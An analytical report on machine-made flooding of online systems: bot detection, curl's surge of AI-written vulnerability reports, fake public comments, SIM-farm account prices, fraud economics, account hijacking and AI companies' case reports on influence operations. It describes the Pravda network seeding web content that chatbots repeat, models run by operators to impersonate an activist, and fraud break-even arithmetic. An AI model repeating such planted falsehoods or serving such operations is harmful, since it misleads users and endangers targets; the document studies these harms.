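Ng and Carley note that the same detector still found about 20% bots in data from 2023 to 2025. The number of bots may have kept pace with the number of people, or the detector may still catch the old kind of bot but miss the new kind. Ng and Carley also had three small open-weight models write 20 tweets each. BotHunter gave them an average score of 0.69, just below the study's threshold of 0.70 for calling an account a bot.

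*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), by Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, describes fox8, a botnet (network of bots) of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write posts, many of them promoting dubious cryptocurrency sites. The researchers found the accounts by searching for phrases that the model produces when it declines a request, which the operator had let through unread. Standard detectors could not reliably tell the accounts from human ones. The search would have missed a network whose operator filtered out those phrases, so the study shows that such networks existed by 2023 but not how many there were.

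On 25 August 2026, according to Fortune, bots made 61.9% of the requests that the internet company Cloudflare handled, and people made 38.1%. Fortune calls these "search requests", but Cloudflare handles requests for web pages of all kinds. A request is a program asking a site for a page, and bots can make most requests without causing harm. If someone asks a chatbot to compare hotels, and it opens 20 pages while the person opens one to book, bots make 95% of the requests. Search engines and price-comparison services send bots too. The figure matters to whoever pays for the servers, but it doesn't support the "dead internet" idea that most of what people meet online comes from machines.

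### How a queue falls behind

Overload is easier to connect with harm, because somebody has to deal with each item. A team of reviewers that receives 40 items a day and can clear 50 will keep up. If 20 machine-made items a day start to arrive as well, the backlog grows by 10 a day. After 30 days, 300 items are waiting, and a new one waits six days for its turn. Genuine items wait as long as machine-made ones, unless the reviewers can tell them apart without reading them.

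If the extra items stop on day 30, the team has spare capacity for only 10 backlogged items a day, so it needs another 30 days to catch up.

Trouble also starts before arrivals exceed capacity. In the simplest textbook model, where arrivals and checking times vary at random, an item spends an average of

1 / (c − a)

days in the system, where c is the number of items reviewers can clear in a day and a is the number that arrive. With c = 50 and a = 40, that is a tenth of a day, or 2.4 hours. With a = 49 it is a full day. Nine extra items a day make everyone wait ten times as long, although the team can still handle the total.

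A real team can hire more people, work faster or turn items away. The model also holds the average effort per item constant. If machine-made items are longer or more complicated than the old ones, c falls while a rises.

### curl's vulnerability reports

The best-documented case is curl, a free program and code library for moving data across the internet. It runs in phones, cars and televisions, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. Outsiders send the project reports of suspected vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker could exploit. For years the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting real vulnerabilities.

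In the autumn of 2025, the curl security team's load was manageable. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes a team of seven receiving three or four reports a week. Assessing a report took from hours to several days and usually involved more than one person. Most reports did not identify a security problem.

In January 2026 the project received seven reports within 16 hours, none of which identified a vulnerability, bringing the year's total to 20, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* (2026). The project ended the bounty to remove the incentive to submit poorly researched reports.

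Bad reports became rare, but the queue got longer. *Nödrop*, in the Swedish trade paper Elektroniktidningen, reports that by April curl was receiving about one report a day, compared with one every 50 hours in 2025, and that 15% to 16% were confirmed vulnerabilities. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg writes that false reports had practically disappeared since the spring, although every one of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI in some way. It's hard to say how much ending the bounty helped, because models were getting better at finding bugs during the same months and the number of reports rose even though nobody was being paid.

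Accurate reports are a harder problem than false ones because the team can't throw them away. In *The pressure* (2026), written in May, Stenberg describes spending almost every working day on reports because, as in the queue model, the backlog grows unless the team clears them about as fast as they arrive. Better reports also take longer to assess, according to Stenberg's October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The team could therefore assess fewer reports in the same amount of time, even as more arrived.

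The slides include an example of the imbalance from Contrast Security, a security company. An AI scan of one large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. An engineer who spent half an hour reviewing each finding would need 1,780 hours, which would cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times the price of the scan. A sensible team would start with the 1,000 findings that the scan rated as serious, but even those would take 500 hours at the same rate.

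curl has tried most of the ways to shorten a queue. It stopped arrivals altogether by refusing reports from 1 July to 3 August, a break announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Afterwards, in *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while. But the load came back. In the second half of October about ten reports a day arrived for several days running, according to the newsletter *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026. The project also limited each contributor to two open proposals for code changes at a time.

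The curl project next tried to find more reviewers. Since 26 October, people who find minor vulnerabilities have had to report them in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that each report will take as much work as before and that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit each flaw before a fix is released. The change covers nearly all reports, since more than 90% of those in recent years fell below the threshold for private handling.

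In November curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email, about three months' worth at the previous autumn's rate. They came from a free scanning service run by Anthropic, which a curl maintainer had asked to check the code. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. Following the advice in the remaining report would have created the vulnerability it described, which is a good reason not to clear the queue by accepting an AI's patches unread.

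Users of curl have mostly benefited so far, because each confirmed report leads to a fix. As of May, the project had not published a high-severity vulnerability since October 2023. The burden has fallen on the maintainers, whom Stenberg describes as strained and overloaded, and who have less time for other work. Everyone else could be harmed if a serious report waits behind dozens of trivial ones, or if the few people able to judge it give up. People from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they see the same trend. None of this requires malice, since uses of AI that are individually reasonable can cause damage when there are enough of them.

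### Scientific papers and public consultations

Research papers are often screened in several stages, so reducing the work at one stage can add to it at the next. In October 2025 the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before formal review, changed its rules for computer science. It said that AI models had made survey articles quick to write and that hundreds were arriving every month. It now accepts surveys and opinion papers in that field only after a journal or conference has reviewed them. This protects arXiv's volunteer moderators by relying on peer reviewers, who are also volunteers.

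Those reviewers have begun to use AI themselves. The machine-learning conference ICLR received about 19,500 papers and 75,800 reviews for its 2026 meeting. *Nature* reported in November 2025 that Pangram's detector classified 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated, but only about 1% of the papers. AI lets reviewers complete more reviews, but it may not increase the amount of actual checking, since an author who gets a fluent, generic review may learn nothing from it. A small backlog therefore would not show that papers were being checked well.

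Public consultations were being flooded with fake comments before language models could write well. The US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules in 2017, and the New York attorney general's office concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced 8.5 million of the fake comments, and one college student submitted 7.7 million under invented names.

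Many of those comments used the same few templates, so analysts could group them. A language model can word each comment differently, so analysts can no longer rely on shared templates. In 2019 a student, Max Weiss, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a health-insurance proposal in Idaho and submitted them through the official website. They made up more than half of the comments received. In a follow-up test, people did no better than guessing when asked to tell them from human comments. Weiss then told the agency, which removed them.

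Neither case shows that fake comments changed a decision. Officials are supposed to weigh the arguments in comments, not count the comments, which limits the effect of volume. But they can only weigh arguments they find, and a small clinic's objection is easier to miss among 100,000 differently worded letters than among 100,000 copies of the same letter.

### The Pravda network and chatbots

Flooding might also influence AI systems that read the web for people. The Pravda network's copied articles could reach chatbots through training data, as Schroeder and colleagues fear, or through the web searches chatbots run to answer questions. Some researchers call this "grooming".

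NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. About a third of the 450 answers repeated the claim, and 56 linked to one of the network's articles. NewsGuard took this as evidence that the network had influenced the chatbots.

Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues disagreed in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They put 13 questions to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 5% repeated a false claim and 8% referred to a Pravda site, mostly in reply to questions about obscure claims that reliable outlets had hardly covered. They attribute this to a "data void", a topic with so little good material that a search turns up whatever exists.

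The two rates conflict less than they appear to. NewsGuard chose claims it knew the network had spread and asked three questions about each: a neutral one, a leading one that assumed the claim was true, and one in the style of someone who wanted to spread it. This is a reasonable way to test whether a chatbot can fail, but it exaggerates how often an ordinary user would see it fail. Alyukov and colleagues' test is closer to ordinary use, though it used only 13 questions.

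I find the data-void explanation more convincing for these results because it accounts for where the failures cluster. But the network still bears some responsibility, because a data void does harm only when somebody fills it with falsehoods, and an operator who publishes on every subject will fill many of them without planning to. The results don't show that the articles changed the models themselves. Researchers could test this by asking the same questions with web search switched off. If the false answers disappeared, the problem would lie in the search results, and a few reliable articles on each neglected subject might fix it. If the false answers remained, developers would have to clean their training data.

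Neither study measured how often people ask chatbots about these claims. The network does best on subjects that hardly anyone has written about, and probably few people look them up.

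## Prices and login data on fake and stolen accounts

The Pravda network doesn't need accounts because it publishes on its own websites. Most other operations work on platforms that require them, so they must open new accounts or steal existing ones. Vendors sell both kinds, and researchers can track the prices. Security companies also count attempts to open or hijack accounts on the websites they protect. These data show what accounts cost and how often someone tries to get them, but not what happened to the victims.

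### Why phone numbers are scarce

Most platforms use SMS verification for new accounts, texting a one-time code to a phone number for the user to type in. This proves only that the user can read messages sent to that number. Platforms treat it as a sign of a real person because most people have only one or two numbers.

A phone company has to issue each number, usually on a paid SIM card. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, vendors run farms of thousands of SIM cards and sell the verification codes that arrive on them. The buyer pays for one message and never owns the card. One card can serve hundreds of platforms, so vendors recover its cost from popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram, then profit from the rest. Help Net Security's *A single platform powers SIM farm proxy networks across 17 countries* (2026) describes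 farms that also rent out mobile internet connections, at 94 or more locations, mostly in the United States.

Vendors also sell codes from virtual numbers, which businesses can rent by the thousand. These numbers are cheap, but they often carry data that identifies the company behind them, and many platforms now block them. Platforms find it much harder to tell a farm's physical SIM card from an ordinary customer's.

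Platforms differ in how strictly they apply the check. *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited* (2023) describes opening test accounts at several companies. Google accepted the same phone number for two accounts, while Amazon required a different number for each. Facebook accepted an email address instead, but blocked further accounts opened in quick succession.

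Some phone numbers are free. *Your Code is 0000* (2023) studied disposable numbers whose incoming messages anyone can read on a public website. Nearly 80% of the messages contained a one-time code. Messages linked to fake accounts had risen from thousands a year in a 2018 measurement to millions. A stranger who reads the next code sent to a number might be able to take over the user's account.

### The Cambridge index

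*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), the first systematic record of the market for fake accounts. The index gives the daily price of an SMS verification for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

The researchers found 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the ten largest. COTSI's *Methodology* lists five that feed the index, though the university says the index uses four at any one time. The researchers chose vendors that openly publish both their prices and their stock, meaning the number of verifications on offer. A program collects these figures and calculates an average weighted by stock:

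average price = (s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + …) / (s₁ + s₂ + …)

where p is one vendor's price and s is that vendor's stock. Suppose one vendor offers 900,000 verifications at $0.05 and another offers 100,000 at $0.50. The weighted average is $0.095, whereas a simple average of the two prices would be $0.275. The index therefore leans towards whatever vendors have most of, which may not be what works best.

The averages below cover the year to July 2025.

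| Country, across platforms | Price | Platform, across countries | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok and LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X and Instagram | $0.10 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. Prices elsewhere are very low. At X's average price, verifying all 1,140 accounts in the fox8 botnet would have cost about $114.

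Some verification codes fail, however. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from whether the vendors used virtual or physical SIM cards. If a vendor gives no refunds, the expected cost of a verified account is the price of a code divided by the success rate. At ten cents per code, an account costs about 48 cents with a 21% success rate and 11 cents with a 90% success rate. A failed registration can also lead the platform to ban the internet address it came from, which the operator then has to replace.

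An operator who keeps the SIM card can instead spread its cost over several accounts. *Identity Amortization* (2026) uses prices from an older study of Google accounts by Thomas and colleagues, in which a code cost 14 cents and a SIM card between 14 and 42 cents. If one card verifies five accounts, each account costs between 3 and 8 cents. The prices are out of date, as the paper acknowledges, but the arithmetic still applies to anyone who needs accounts in bulk. However, a platform that catches one of the five can look for others with the same number.

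An operator can often get around one country's high prices by buying a phone number somewhere cheaper. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the index's creators, points out that a Facebook account registered in Russia can post about American elections without most users noticing where it was registered. Japan's high prices therefore do little to keep fake accounts away from Japanese Facebook users. But WhatsApp and Telegram tie accounts to visible phone numbers, so somebody who wants to pass as Japanese on those apps needs a Japanese number.

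In The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025), Roozenbeek suggests that stricter vetting of new accounts may be another reason why accounts on messaging apps cost more, and describes X as "quite lax" by comparison. By December 2025, X had begun to show which country an account comes from, but many vendors sell ways around such labels.

### Prices before elections

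The researchers also looked at the price of a verification on eight large platforms in the 30 days before each of 61 national elections. The price rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. The researchers found no link between elections and prices on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram.

They suspect that influence operations were buying local numbers. Prices did rise on the two apps where a local number is most useful, which fits this explanation. But prices also rise when supply falls, as it would if phone companies or platforms blocked more numbers before a vote. Even if demand rose, some of the increase might have come from fraudsters or ordinary campaigners sending bulk messages.

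Sales figures could help separate these explanations. If more people wanted numbers, sales should have risen along with prices, while a shortage should have reduced sales. The index records stock, not sales, and stock could fall in either case.

The increase is also small in dollar terms. At WhatsApp's average price, 15% adds about 15 cents per account, or $150 per thousand. That would hardly discourage a campaign with any budget, so the finding is more useful as a possible sign of activity than as evidence that rising prices deter it.

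### What prices cannot show

A price list doesn't show how many accounts people bought or why. A buyer might want to promote a singer, steal from a pensioner, or report a critic until the platform blocks that person. COTSI also identifies several vendors, including one in the index, as suspected resellers, so adding up the vendors' stock could count some phone numbers twice.

Some buyers have legitimate reasons. *Victim as a Service* (2025) used a paid verification service to open accounts for invented people, and a model then played those people in conversations with scammers. ChinaTechNews' *The new threat from Russia and China is in your mobile phone* (2026) reports that British shoppers and users of dating apps get temporary numbers to protect their privacy, although this may expose their data to the Russian and Chinese companies that supply them. However, the index probably misses much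 of what governments do. Anton Dek, who led the index research, says state operators often rely on their own closed systems, though they may outsource some work to smaller vendors.

Prices also don't show how long an account lasts before the platform blocks it. WhatsApp told The Star that it screens users with technical and behavioural signals as well as phone numbers. A ten-cent account blocked within an hour can cost more per message than a one-dollar account that lasts a year.

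Every year NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, tests how well platforms respond to fake engagement. It buys reactions to harmless posts made for the test and measures how many the platforms detect and remove. Its sixth test found that commercial manipulation was still widely available. In an earlier round, €10 bought 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. A comment therefore cost 50 times as much as a like, perhaps partly because somebody had to write it, which an AI model can now do for almost nothing.

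Vendors also sell verifications for OpenAI. An abusive customer whom an AI company bans may therefore pay a small fee to return under another phone number, unless the company can recognise them in some other way.

### When cheaper labour makes fraud pay

Fraudsters spend time on potential victims as well as money on accounts. Sending an email costs almost nothing, but dealing with a reply takes hours. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) argues that this is why email fraudsters tell such a far-fetched and well-known story. A believable story would attract many people who become suspicious before they pay. An absurd one puts them off at the start, so the fraudster can spend time on the few who are likely to send money.

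Herley expressed the problem as a balance between the gain from people who pay and the labour wasted on people who do not. With the cost of accounts added, which is not in the original, fraud pays when

d·t·G > (1 − d)·f·C + c

Here d is the share of people who would pay if the fraudster dealt with them. The share of these payers who reply is t, and the share of everyone else who replies is f. G is the net gain from a payer, C is the labour spent on a non-payer who replies, and c is the account cost per person contacted. Solving for d gives the smallest share of payers at which the fraud breaks even:

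d = (f·C + c) / (t·G + f·C)

Suppose G is $2,000, t is 0.1 and f is 0.01. An account costs $0.10 and lasts for 100 contacts, so c is $0.001. The account price comes from the Cambridge index, and the other inputs are illustrative. If a person spends $20 worth of time on each non-payer who replies, the fraud breaks even when about 1 person in 1,000 would pay. If a model handles each of those non-payers for $0.20, the fraud breaks even at about 1 in 67,000.

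| Account | Break-even share with $20 of labour | Break-even share with $0.20 of labour |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10, lasts 100 contacts | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 67,000 |
| $0.10, lasts 10 contacts | 1 in 950 | 1 in 17,000 |
| $4.93 (Japan), lasts 100 contacts | 1 in 800 | 1 in 3,900 |

The account's price hardly matters when labour is expensive. A ten-cent account makes up about 0.5% of the expected cost of a contact when labour costs $20, but a third when labour costs $0.20. Cheaper conversation therefore makes phone numbers more important to a fraudster's profits. It also makes it more important for platforms to block accounts quickly, because blocking an account ten times sooner has the same effect as raising its price tenfold.

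Suppose the fraudster contacts a million people, 100 of whom would pay if they replied. Ten of them reply and pay $20,000 in total. About 10,000 other people also reply, and dealing with them costs $200,000 with human staff or $2,000 with a model. The fraudster also spends $1,000 on 10,000 accounts. The fraudster would lose about $181,000 with human staff but make about $17,000 with a model. If the victims would trust only a Japanese phone number, the accounts would cost $49,300, and the fraudster would lose money even with a model.

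Cheap labour also gives fraudsters less reason to tell an absurd story. Suppose a more believable story raises t from 0.1 to 0.3 but also raises f from 0.01 to 0.1. Human staff would then have to deal with about 100,000 people who never pay, at a cost of $2 million. A model could do it for $20,000, and the profit in the example would rise from $17,000 to $39,000. If fraudsters follow this logic, their messages should become harder to recognise as the cost of answering replies falls.

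Herley also considers a fraudster who scores people in advance and approaches only the most promising. In the main example, the score ranks a payer above a non-payer 90% of the time. The most profitable cut-off depends on

(1 − d)/d × C/G

where C is now the cost of each failed approach. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 would pay and G is ten times C, so that this quantity is about 100. On Herley's curve, the fraudster should then approach only about 5% of the payers and 0.03% of everyone else. If C falls to a hundredth of its old value, the quantity falls to about 1, and the best strategy is to approach 82% of the payers and 18% of everyone else. The number of victims rises about 16-fold, but the number of other people who have to deal with an attempt rises more than 600-fold.

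Real costs may already be that low. In Squire's simulated marketplace fraud, running the models for a whole conversation cost at most 1.5 cents. Herley's later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, classifies carefully researched phishing as an attack that does not scale, because each target takes separate effort. Models still need to research each target separately, but this research can cost cents where it used to take a person's time.

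The model leaves out several things that could limit the growth of fraud. It treats t and G as fixed, but if many fraudsters contact the same people, some payers will have no money left and others will have learned to be suspicious. Getting the money out can also remain expensive. Herley's later article explains that banks reverse most fraudulent transfers they discover, so thieves recruit "money mules" to receive the money and send it on by an irreversible method. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers. Making conversation cheaper does not increase the supply of mules, and G falls if they become scarcer.

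### The market for hijacked accounts

A hijacked account can be worth far more than a new one because it comes with friends, a history and sometimes a balance. One common way to get such accounts is credential stuffing, in which attackers take user names and passwords stolen from one site and try them in bulk on others. It works because people reuse passwords. It pays when

s·V > k

where s is the share of stolen pairs that work, V is the value of an account and k is the cost of one attempt. If 1 pair in 1,000 opened an account worth $40, each attempt would bring in 4 cents on average, so even a tiny success rate can be profitable. Ordinary scripts can make the attempts, and attackers used them long before language models existed.

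HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) gives median prices for stolen accounts on one criminal marketplace. HUMAN sells protection against account theft, and its traffic figures cover only some of its customers.

| Type of account | Price in 2025 | Price in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One cryptocurrency exchange | Under $500 | Up to $4,500 |
| One email provider | $350 | $999.50 |
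| One hotel chain's loyalty scheme | $201 | $40.50 |
| One national airline | $175 | $45.50 |

HUMAN takes a rising price as a sign that better defences have made accounts scarce, and a falling price as a sign that attackers have found an easier way in. But the price also depends on how much a buyer expects to get out of the account. An account that holds $5,000 and offers a 10% chance of getting the money out is worth at most $500 to a buyer. If the chance doubled, a buyer could pay up to $1,000, and the higher price would reflect a greater risk to the owner. The rise in the price of cryptocurrency accounts could also come from sellers offering accounts with larger balances. The figures don't show which explanation is right.

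At the median HUMAN customer, the share of login traffic that tried to hijack an account rose from 2.6% in 2024 to 3.4% in 2025. At the 90th percentile of customers, the share was about 42%. Yet the total number of attempts fell by more than 30%. A few large targets can account for much of the total but barely affect the median. For example, HUMAN blocked more than 163 million attempts at one betting company in December 2024, but only 1.75 million in August 2025.

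Some attackers now avoid the password check. HUMAN counted an average of 402,000 attempts per customer in 2025 to abuse accounts after login, up from 93,000 the year before. One way to avoid the check is to steal a session token, the small piece of data that keeps a user signed in. A thief with a working token needs neither the password nor the extra code that many sites ask for. In August 2026, somebody released records from 5,871 infected machines on Telegram. The records included thousands of working tokens for technology and AI services, according to *Inside the underground market for AI access* by the security company Okta. A stolen AI account would also let an abuser use a commercial model under somebody else's name, which makes the abuser harder for the model's maker to find.

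The number of fake accounts HUMAN detected rose from about 218,000 per customer in 2023 to 1.48 million in 2025. The increase may reflect more fake accounts, better detection or both. It is also not evidence that AI caused any growth. HUMAN says offers for new users attract fake accounts, and people can collect the same sign-up bonus many times without using a language model.

### Bots posing as agents and agents that look like people

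Websites used to have a fairly good reason to distrust automated logins. Now some customers ask an AI agent to pay a bill or change a booking, and the agent has to sign in as them. The website must therefore decide whether a program logging in is acting for the account's owner or stealing from them.

A visitor's software normally sends the website a name identifying itself, but it can send any name. In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* reports that the security company Cequence identified this as credential stuffing. The visits numbered about 1.5 times all the genuine agent visits Cequence counted across five industries that week.

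In this case, criminals exploited an AI agent's reputation. There is no sign that an AI agent broke into accounts, and an ordinary script could have made every visit. The errors suggest that this attempt achieved little, though the attackers may have done better on sites that trusted the agent's name.

Cequence found the opposite disguise at a large telecoms company, where automated traffic looked like people using an ordinary desktop browser. The traffic appeared the day after a consumer platform launched a personal agent in September, and within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors signed in, passed the extra security check, looked at bills and put devices in shopping baskets. Their automation became clear when the browser was updated. The company's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but this traffic switched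 almost completely within 48 hours, as it would if one operator had updated all its machines. Cequence judged the traffic harmless, and the company let it continue under observation.

Arkose Labs, which also sells bot protection, found the same problem among its own customers between July and September 2026. According to *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026), 97.7% of the agent sessions Arkose considered legitimate gave no verified identity. Meta's personal agent, Muse, appears to websites as a Chrome browser. Another agent, Instinct, uses techniques that criminals also use, so 96.8% of its sessions looked like a medium or high risk. Arkose did not link any session from either agent to an attack.

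A website that blocks whatever looks suspicious would therefore turn away nearly all of Instinct's users. But a website that admits every visitor with a familiar agent's name would have let in the credential stuffing. Arkose judged 77.4% of agent sessions legitimate, compared with 7.9% of sessions from known bots, so treating every agent as an attacker would be wrong most of the time. These percentages depend on Arkose's judgement of what each visitor intended. They also come from companies that bought protection, and those companies may attract more attacks than most.

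Cequence advises websites to watch what visitors do and to save extra checks for payments and changes to an account. In its October sample of 281,627 agent visits, 85% only read pages or compared products. About one in seven involved booking, buying, signing in or managing an account, where a mistake could cost a customer money.

Even behaviour can be hard to interpret. Cequence says it blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts at one consumer technology brand in 31 days, and that about 82% of this traffic would have passed conventional bot detection. In *What the Rest of the Industry Isn't Telling You*, Siefker (2026), a Cequence sales executive, calls it a coordinated attack but also writes that "real end users" were behind some of the traffic, which came from home automation systems, connectors for AI assistants and custom tools. Some of it used valid login details. At least some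 of these users may have been trying to control their own devices through software that the brand had not approved.

The total doesn't show how many of the logins were attempted thefts, because automated tools retry so often. About 4,700 tools that each tried to log in once an hour would make 3.5 million attempts in 31 days, and Siefker mentions traffic from thousands of internet addresses. The brand may have had good reasons to block these attempts, but a blocked login is not necessarily an attempted theft. To count the attempted thefts, somebody would have to ask the account owners whether they had authorised the software.

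## Case reports of influence operations, scams and break-ins that used AI

Prices and login counts don't show what people do with the accounts they buy or steal. AI companies can see more of this, because abusers type plans, drafts and even reports to their bosses into the companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic ban the accounts they catch and publish some of the cases, which aren't a random sample. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, presents its cases as the most notable and novel ones rather than as typical misuse. The published cases are good evidence of what abusers have managed to do with AI, but not of how often they do it.

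### The Breakout Scale

Both companies rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo devised in 2020, before joining OpenAI. It has six categories.

| Category | How far the operation spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | Stayed in one community on one platform |
| 2 | Reached other communities on one platform, or used several platforms without spreading beyond its own network |
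| 3 | Reached real communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Got into mainstream media |
| 5 | Drew a public response from politicians, celebrities or similar figures |
| 6 | Led to a change of policy, another concrete action or a call for violence |

The scale records the furthest point an operation reached, not how many people saw it or were persuaded by it. An article on an established news site puts an operation in Category 4 even if hardly anyone reads it, while a rumour that a million people share on social media can stay in Category 3.

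Investigators also apply the scale differently. Anthropic put an automated fake-news operation in Bangladesh in Category 3 because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence of a wider audience. OpenAI looks for signs of a real audience at that level. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) also questioned the company's own decision a year earlier to put a Russian operation in Category 3, a rating based largely on apparent "information partnerships". The operation's main X account had 172 followers. A difference of one category is therefore weak evidence that one operation was more successful than another.

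In May 2024, OpenAI reported on five influence operations, none of which scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The company said at the time that its models had not meaningfully increased the operations' reach, Silicon Republic's *OpenAI disrupts threat actors that were using its AI models* reports.

### Bot accounts and fake news sites

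The main case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) is a business that sold political influence to clients in several countries. It ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook, each with its own personality and political leaning. Claude wrote their comments and decided whether an account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The people behind the business supplied the clients and the political aims.

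This is one of the closest real cases to the AI swarm that Schroeder and colleagues describe. The accounts had lasting identities and responded to what other users posted, though Anthropic does not report that they tested messages and learned from the results. They engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but that count could include likes that the real users never noticed. None of their posts went viral, but the operator wanted long-term contact instead, so this doesn't mean the operation failed. Nobody measured whether it changed any opinions.

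In a September 2026 report, Anthropic traced about 70 fake local news sites to a French advertising agency that had used Claude to produce at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other X accounts posted comments to promote them. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and gave real journalists' stories a political slant, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different readers. People chose the audiences and set up the sites. Anthropic said the political slant depended on who was paying, but it could not confirm who the customers were.

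The network published about 127 articles per site, but most drew little visible engagement, and Anthropic put the network in Category 2. The method may not work, or it may have needed more time. Anthropic says it stopped the network early, and the agency had designed the articles partly to raise the sites' search rankings, which takes time. Coordinated publishing exposed the network. In September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. The TeleTwin experiments suggest that a slower schedule and more varied wording would have made this coordination harder to spot.

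Another Category 2 operation shows that the rating is a poor measure of danger. Anthropic linked it to an exiled Iranian opposition movement. Its operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy the activist's style and hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to Claude. The operation also built profiles of people inside Iran, including their arrest history. Someone living under a government that jails dissidents could suffer badly after confiding in an impersonator, even if the operation reaches no one else.

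### False reports against dissidents

An operation can also silence someone without reaching an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Communist Party. The reports referred to hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics. The known use of ChatGPT was mostly to edit documents, and the staff also ran Chinese open-weight models on their own computers.

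One target was a critic on X called Hui Bo. According to the user's reports, operators posted abuse under Hui's posts, provoked angry replies and then filed thousands of complaints that the replies broke X's rules. They also created dozens of lookalike accounts. By 29 November 2025, X had restricted Hui's account, and several lookalikes appeared in search results. OpenAI could see both directly but could not confirm that the complaints were sent or that they caused the restriction.

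If the complaints did cause it, the operators succeeded by misusing X's moderation system, without persuading any of X's users. A flood of complaints would help, because moderators who receive thousands about one account have little time to check each one. It is unclear whether a model wrote any of the complaints. Anthropic banned another operator, who worked in Chinese and was planning mass complaints against Uyghur journalists abroad.

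The same ChatGPT user had also asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later returned with a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI found some of the campaign's material online, and almost nobody had looked at it. The most-watched YouTube video had four views, and the most popular image on the art site Pixiv had 108. By the operators' own count, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

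X's August 2026 claim about 200,000 Chinese bots involves far more accounts, but, as in Ng and Carley's data, the number of accounts is weak evidence of reach. Verifying 200,000 accounts would cost about $20,000 at the Cambridge index's average price for X.

### A fake think tank and seven fake journalists

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes "Dark Clark", the operation with OpenAI's highest rating. It was run from Russia and aimed mostly at damaging Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. The operation used AI mainly for office work.

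The operation's best-documented success began with emails to schools in Peru. The operators posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a Peruvian outlet covered one such event. A Polish news report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring entry to people who professed support for Bandera. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the first it had placed at that level, because politicians in several countries had apparently responded to it.

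The operators also ran a think tank, the Social Research Center, through an invented manager called Mia Clark. They hired and paid local researchers, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Lautman, in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, reports that the centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western*, reports that the Bolivian government denied it was about to cut off water to La Paz after a fake recording in which a water company employee made that claim.

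The operators used ChatGPT to translate and edit material and to help with some of the forgeries, but mostly to report to their superiors. Those reports are unreliable because the operators also asked ChatGPT to help them find incidents they could take credit for even if they had played no part (CNA, *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*). OpenAI confirmed that articles about the school events had appeared, and the Polish politician responded publicly, but the claim that the operators had tricked the schools depends much more on their own word.

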